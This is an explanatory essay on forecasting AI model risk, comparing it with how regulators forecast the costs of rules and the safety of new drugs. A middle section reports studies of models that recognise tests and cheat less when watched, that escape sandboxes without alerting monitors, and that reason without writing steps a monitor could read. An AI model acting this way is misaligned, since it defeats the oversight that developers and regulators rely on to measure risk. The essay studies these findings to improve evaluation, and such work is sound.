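*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates how likely each query is to produce a bad answer, even if the chance is tiny, instead of counting bad answers. Jones and colleagues then measure how fast the risk from the riskiest queries rises as the sample grows. They found that this growth follows a regular curve, a power law, so they can extend it to samples far larger than any test.

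In an invented example of how the extrapolation could work, the tenth riskiest of 1,000 test queries (the top 1 percent) produces a bad answer once in 100 million attempts, and the riskiest (the top 0.1 percent) once in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will produce a bad answer once in 100 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 once in ten. A developer that only counted bad answers in the test would probably have seen none.

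The researchers tested the method by predicting the risk among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900. For misuse, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is very loose compared with regulatory cost studies, which often call a forecast accurate only if it is within 25 percent. But a forecast within a factor of ten can distinguish a danger that will probably never appear from one that will appear every day, which may be all a developer needs when choosing safeguards.

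Jones and colleagues warn that the forecasts can depend heavily on which queries are in the test, and that the actual risk after release also varies by chance. The method assumes that later users will ask roughly the same sort of questions as those in the test. A sample of ordinary questions cannot predict what happens when someone finds a new way past the safeguards or connects the model to the internet by mistake.

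OpenAI has tried to make its samples more realistic with what it calls production evaluations. It takes real ChatGPT conversations, with personal details removed, deletes the old model's last answer and has the unreleased model write a new one. The rate of bad answers can serve as a forecast for the weeks after release. This method works better for chat than for long tasks, where the model's next step depends on how real websites and programs respond. People may also use a more capable model for things they never asked the old one to do.

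### When a model suspects a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars broke the same assumption because engineers had programmed them to recognise the laboratory test and reduce emissions during it. A language model can recognise a test without being programmed to, because its training data includes a great deal about AI testing. Some test scenarios also look artificial, such as a made-up company with three employees and an unlocked safe.

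AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In 96 percent of the runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

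A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes the results misleading only if it changes the model's behavior. Suppose a model cheats on 30 percent of tasks it believes are real and 5 percent of those it believes are tests. If it suspects a test in 43 percent of runs, testers will measure a cheating rate of about 19 percent. If it suspects one in 96 percent, they will measure 6 percent, even though the model would cheat just as often in real use.

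There is little evidence on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) tested how often Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task designed to tempt it. Adding a line stating that the environment measured the behaviour of AI agents reduced the rate from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 and 53 percent). The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, very obvious hint, and its author describes it as tentative. It does show why a low cheating rate in a test can mean either that a model is more honest or that it is better at recognising tests.

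Anthropic's investigators instead use tools that read a model's internal states and score whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. For Mythos 5.2 this happened in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The figure is lower than AISI's 96 percent partly because it counts only suspicion that influenced a choice, and partly because the tests differ. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of suspicion.

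Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought nothing was real, rather than dismissing it as an artefact of the test.

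Developers can rely less on tests by monitoring models after release, usually with a second AI model that reads what the first one does. AISI tested this kind of monitoring by letting models try to escape a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of the total. AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

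Reading the model's reasoning as well should catch more, but models are getting better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down. 凤凰网科技 reports that, without written steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

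## What the regulatory record implies for AI risk forecasts

A developer that rates a new model's risk as "low" is forecasting how often the model will do harm, how much people will use it, and how well the safeguards will work. AI developers have a very short track record, so regulators' errors are the best available guide to where these forecasts may go wrong.

| Forecast about a model | Closest regulatory counterpart | Usual error in regulators' forecasts |
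|---|---|---|
| What safety measures will cost | Compliance cost | Often too high; no clear pattern in Germany |
| How much harm safeguards will prevent | Predicted benefits | Often too high |
| How much people will use the model | Number of cases | Either direction |
| Risk of the tested version, which the developer then updates | Cost of a rule that lawmakers change after the assessment | Either direction |
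| Results of the developer's own tests | Industry's cost data | Favourable to industry, so costs too high |

### Costs and effects of safeguards

Safeguards add to a developer's expenses, slow its work and lose it customers. It may have to run a second model that reads conversations, refuse some harmless requests and postpone releases. As with the cost of complying with other regulations, the firm that bears the cost also estimates it, and a high estimate helps the firm while legislators are deciding whether to make the safeguard compulsory. A developer's warning that a safety rule would ruin its business therefore deserves some of the suspicion that the power companies earned with their forecasts of scrubber costs.

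Anthropic has accepted some of these costs though no law required it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It also waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on making later models more capable. The company has not given a dollar figure for either step, so neither can show whether AI companies overestimate the cost of safety.

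Compliance costs become a worse guide to the cost of AI safeguards over time. A power station has to meet the same limit every year while the equipment gets cheaper, but a safeguard against misuse has to stop attackers who keep learning. If people review flagged conversations, the cost also grows with the number of conversations, much like the cost of German paperwork duties. So cutting a developer's cost estimate by the average error from American environmental rules would be a guess.

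Forecasts of how well AI safeguards work are more like regulators' forecasts of benefits. OSHA's forecasts and the American insulation model overestimated benefits because they assumed good conditions. A developer probably overestimates how well its safeguards work too, because it measures them only against attacks its testers thought of.

A small overestimate of a safeguard's benefit does more damage in AI risk forecasts than in most impact assessments. Suppose people send a model 10,000 dangerous requests. The developer expects its safeguards to stop 99 percent of them, but they stop 97 percent. The forecast ratio for the benefit is 1.02 (9,900 divided by 9,700), which would count as accurate in the pooled studies. Yet 300 requests get through instead of 100. Developers should therefore forecast the harm that remains, because a forecast of the share prevented can be nearly right even when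 the remaining harm is three times what they expected.

### Use, updates and the developer's own tests

Regulators have misjudged the number of cases in both directions, sometimes badly, as with Austria's subsidy for pandemic losses. AI developers probably expect too little use, because most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, and people find more uses for a more capable model. Developers have an advantage over ministries because they can count every request that reaches their own servers. But one use may be a single question today and several hours of unsupervised work a year later, with many more chances to do harm.

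Lawmakers may change a rule after officials assess it, but once it takes effect it usually stays the same for years. A developer, by contrast, can retrain an AI model, give it new tools or connect it to new systems at any time after release. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require developers to publish risk assessments for each new or substantially modified model, according to a summary of the July 2026 version by Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Depending on how "substantially" is interpreted, twenty small updates could add up to a different model without any of them requiring a new assessment. The risk can also change while the model stays the same, as when a configuration error connected Anthropic's models to the real internet during a test.

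Developers' own tests resemble industry's cost data because both come from a party with an interest in the result. Their interests are opposite, though, because a power company gains if a regulator thinks a rule is expensive, while a developer gains if a regulator thinks its model is safe. The carmakers' laboratory tests are a closer match, and so are the tests of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. This can happen without cheating, because a developer tests a product on the data it has, and hospitals have different patients.

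### How two modest errors make a tenfold miss

Risk forecasts, like cost forecasts, multiply two factors. Suppose a developer's tests show one harmful event per million uses and it expects 100 million uses in the first year, so it predicts 100 events. If the true rate is two per million and people use the model 500 million times, there are 1,000 events. The developer underestimated the rate by a factor of 2 and use by a factor of 5, so it underestimated the number of events by a factor of 10, which is a forecast ratio of 0.1.

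The safety tests were more accurate than the forecast of use, although someone who saw only the total might conclude that the tests were worthless. With the correct rate and the same forecast of use, the developer would still have predicted only 200 events. If it now improves the model until the rate really is one per million, there will still be 500 events a year.

A range would have warned readers only if it was wide enough. Suppose the developer thinks that each factor could be up to three times higher or lower than its best guess. If the two errors are unrelated, both will seldom be extreme at once, and a reasonable range for the total is a factor of about 4.7 in either direction, or 21 to 470 events. (The 4.7 is 3 to the power of √2, the usual way to combine independent errors that multiply.) If the errors move together, the range grows to a factor of 9, or 11 to 900 events. They may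 well move together, because a more capable model attracts more users and can also do more harm each time. Even the wider range misses the 1,000, because the developer allowed for a threefold error in use and the actual error was fivefold.

The developer could find the error in the rate long before the year is over. It expected ten events in the first 10 million uses, but there would be about 20. If the forecast were right, 20 or more would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. The developer would have to detect the events, though, because a monitor that caught only half of them would record ten, the number forecast.

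### New drugs as a closer comparison

Drug regulators, much like the developers, have to judge from limited tests how much harm a product will do once many people use it. Most of the main trials behind the US FDA's drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist's *Postmarket safety events common in FDA-approved drugs*.

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32 percent) had had at least one safety event. There were 123 events in total: 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and 59 FDA safety communications. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

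The study covers every drug of a decade instead of only the ones that happened to have data, which most studies of environmental rules don't do. It doesn't measure forecasting accuracy directly, though. The FDA publishes no prediction of how many drugs will need a new warning, so nobody can calculate a forecast ratio. Some of the warnings may concern risks that reviewers had suspected and accepted. The study also doesn't count errors in the other direction, such as drugs that proved safer than expected or safe drugs that the FDA refused to approve.

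The figure of one third also depends on what counts as a safety event. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, on preliminary evidence of benefit. Later, 36 of them (69 percent) had a safety action, but that count includes ordinary new warnings on the label. At most 12 of the 52 (23 percent) had an event of the kinds counted in the older study, compared with 32 percent in that study, though the follow-up was shorter. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, on drugs for rare diseases, reports 69 percent for any safety event and 14.5 percent for serious ones. Withdrawals are much rarer. Of 528 drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009, 22 (4.2 percent) left the market, according to *How safe are new drugs?*.

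Measuring how often developers' risk ratings prove wrong will raise the same problem. The rate could be a few percent or two thirds, depending on what counts as an error, so someone has to settle the definition before the results come in.

Hurry seems to matter, but faster reviews don't always precede more safety problems. In the study of 222 drugs, safety events were about 2.2 times as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval and 1.9 times as frequent among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline, but less than half as frequent among drugs reviewed in under 200 days. Perhaps the FDA decides quickly when the evidence raises few concerns. A developer that rushes to release a model to match a competitor looks more like the FDA approving a drug near its deadline.

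Counts of harm also depend on how hard people look. Mooghali and colleagues found later safety actions for 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, but for only 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for such analyses where it already had doubts, but part of the difference probably comes from looking harder. Similarly, Anthropic found a fourth incident in old transcripts only when it widened its search.

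Follow-up is part of the approval system for drugs. Of the 110 drugs approved from 2009 to 2012, 97 had at least one further study required by the FDA at the time of approval, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Under accelerated approval, later studies also check the drug's benefit. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* reports that of 133 cancer uses whose status had been settled by August 2024, 31 (23 percent) were withdrawn, after a median of 3.8 years.

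### Where the comparison fails

Complying with a rule always costs firms something, so evaluators can compare the actual cost with the forecast. Catastrophes seldom happen, so there is usually no outcome to compare with a forecast of their harm. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent a year, another puts it at 5 percent, and five years pass without one. The first forecast implied a 95 percent chance of this and the second a 77 percent chance, so the result favours the first by only about 1.2 to 1.

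Even a correct estimate of the expected deaths from a rare disaster usually looks too high afterward. A 1 percent chance of an event that kills 10,000 people means 100 expected deaths, but 99 times out of 100 nobody dies. This is an extreme case of Simpson's point about skewed costs. Developers can instead check forecasts of lesser events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as how often a model breaks out of its test environment. A good record on those is some reason to trust a forecaster, but it is little evidence of how likely a small incident is to lead to a disaster.

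AI models also change far faster than rules or drugs. German statisticians usually wait two years before they re-measure a rule, and half of the affected drugs in the American study went more than four years without a safety event. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by December, first with Fable 5.1 and then with Fable 5.2. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued for slower progress so that risk prevention can keep up. Fast turnover does help anyone checking forecasts, because a developer that scored its forecasts for every release would collect several results a year, while a ministry may wait a decade for one.

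Attackers also make AI risk different from the risks in the regulatory record. Carmakers adapted to the laboratory test, but there were few of them, and regulators knew who they were. Someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards can publish it, and thousands of people can copy it the same day. Harmful events may then come in bursts. For example, a rate of one per million could hold for months and then jump to fifty per million. Antibiotics similarly lose their effect as bacteria become resistant, but resistance usually takes much longer to spread.

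Finally, a forecast of danger can lead people to prevent it. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities. If no wave of attacks followed, we couldn't tell from that alone whether the judgement was wrong or withholding the model prevented the attacks. Regulators have the same problem when they grant exemptions from a pesticide ban because it looks too expensive, since nobody then learns what the full ban would have cost.

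Impact assessments offer a partial solution, because they forecast each option separately. Before deciding, a developer could write down how much harm it expects with and without the safeguards. Later events would test only the forecast for the option it chose, but nobody could confuse the two forecasts. A limited release gives weak evidence about the other option, because the people who receive it may not be typical users, as with the cyber defenders who received Mythos 5.

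### Testing before release or resilience after it

One response to poor forecasts is to test models more thoroughly before anyone uses them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on choices such as how developers test their safeguards and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He wants a law requiring a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release. Evaluators inside the companies would have "roughly employee-like access". He doesn't think voluntary measures are enough, because one defecting company could endanger the public.

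*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that go in this direction. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before release or internal use, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

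The regulatory record supports this approach more than its error rates suggest, because a poor forecast can still lead to the right decision. The American road-safety agency's forecast of the benefit-cost ratio for the extra brake light was 16 times too high, but the light was still well worth having. A large error matters most when the forecast is close to the limit of acceptable harm, where it can change the decision. A regulator who expects tenfold errors and will tolerate 1,000 harmful events should therefore approve a model only if the forecast is below 100. Also, if a harm can't be undone, regulators can act only before release.

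The proposals have weak points. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", a forecast with no number or date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, by which time developers will probably have replaced today's models several times.

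Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on what happens after release. They want a broad portfolio of defences, of which making models behave as intended is only one part, and they call resilience the most neglected part. Resilience means society can absorb an attack or accident and recover, for example because hospitals can work without their computers and software companies repair security holes quickly. The poor record of forecasts is a good argument for resilience, because a hospital needs a working backup whether attacks turn out to be twice or ten times as common as a developer predicted.

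But resilience also depends on forecasts. Someone has to decide how many vaccines to stockpile and which systems to repair first, and these preparations can take years. They also do little against a harm too large to recover from.

Much of the disagreement is about whether governments and companies can keep the most capable models from people who would misuse them. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case testing one company's model would not protect people from the others. Amodei would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, tighter model security and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If capable models spread despite those measures, the case for resilience gets stronger, including for the harms that Amodei worries about most. For ordinary fraud and hacking, where mistakes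 are frequent and mostly repairable, resilience and quick re-measurement seem like the better approach in either case.

### Four remedies and who requires them

Whichever approach governments prefer, they will need to know how good the forecasts are, and the regulatory record supports four ways of finding out.

The most basic requirement for a forecast that can be checked is a numerical prediction with a range, because nobody can score a rating of "low". If a developer gives ranges that it expects to be right 80 percent of the time, about eight of every ten outcomes should fall inside them. If only four do, the ranges are too narrow, and readers can widen the next one. Developers should predict the incident rate and the amount of use separately, since errors in the two can cancel or multiply. For catastrophic risks, people can score only the predictions about smaller incidents.

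Developers also need a fixed date for measuring again. Germany's two-year rule works because the date doesn't depend on whether anyone wants to know the answer. Without such a date, a planned check may never happen, as with the cost forecast for the EU's data protection law. For a model that may be obsolete in six months, it would make sense to check after one month and three months, and again later for harms that take time to appear. The developer should keep the tested version and the original calculation so that an evaluator can separate forecasting errors from the effects of updates.

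An independent body should do the measuring. German statisticians found large errors in ministries' forecasts, while Austrian ministries evaluated their own projects and found none with a negative result. The evaluators need raw usage data, which METR's reviewers did not have. Independent experts may be hard to keep. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

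The last remedy is to publish a record of errors that lists each forecast beside its outcome. Publication seems to influence governments, as with Australia's lists of overdue reviews. The record should also state how thoroughly each developer searched for harm. Otherwise, the companies that search hardest will appear to have the most dangerous models. Some details would help attackers, and Amodei suggests giving sensitive information only to regulators or independent evaluators.

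Current rules cover parts of this:

| Remedy | What rules already ask for | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical prediction with a range | The EU Code of Practice asks signatories for the probability and severity of each systemic risk | A score or matrix is enough |
| Fixed date for re-measurement | The EU Code asks for monitoring after release and prompt reports of serious incidents | A date for comparing forecast with outcome |
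| Independent measurer | The EU Code asks for access for independent evaluators; the White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for developers to hire outside safety auditors | A duty to measure harm in actual use |
| Published error record | Nothing in the EU Code or in California's law | All of it |

The FRONTIER Act would strengthen the third row. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the July version would require annual independent audits for developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The roughly five largest companies would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation for continuous assessment.

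California's law, SB 53, requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* from Sen. Wiener's office. Ziosi and colleagues describe its purpose as producing evidence for later policy and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. A federal law could still override these state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft, the Great American AI Act, that addresses this question, though the three bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

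Incident reports under a law like this provide only part of the data needed to check a forecast. If a company reports 12 incidents one year and 30 the next, its model may have become more dangerous, or people may have used it two and a half times as much. California would also have to collect the number of uses and ask developers how many incidents they had expected.
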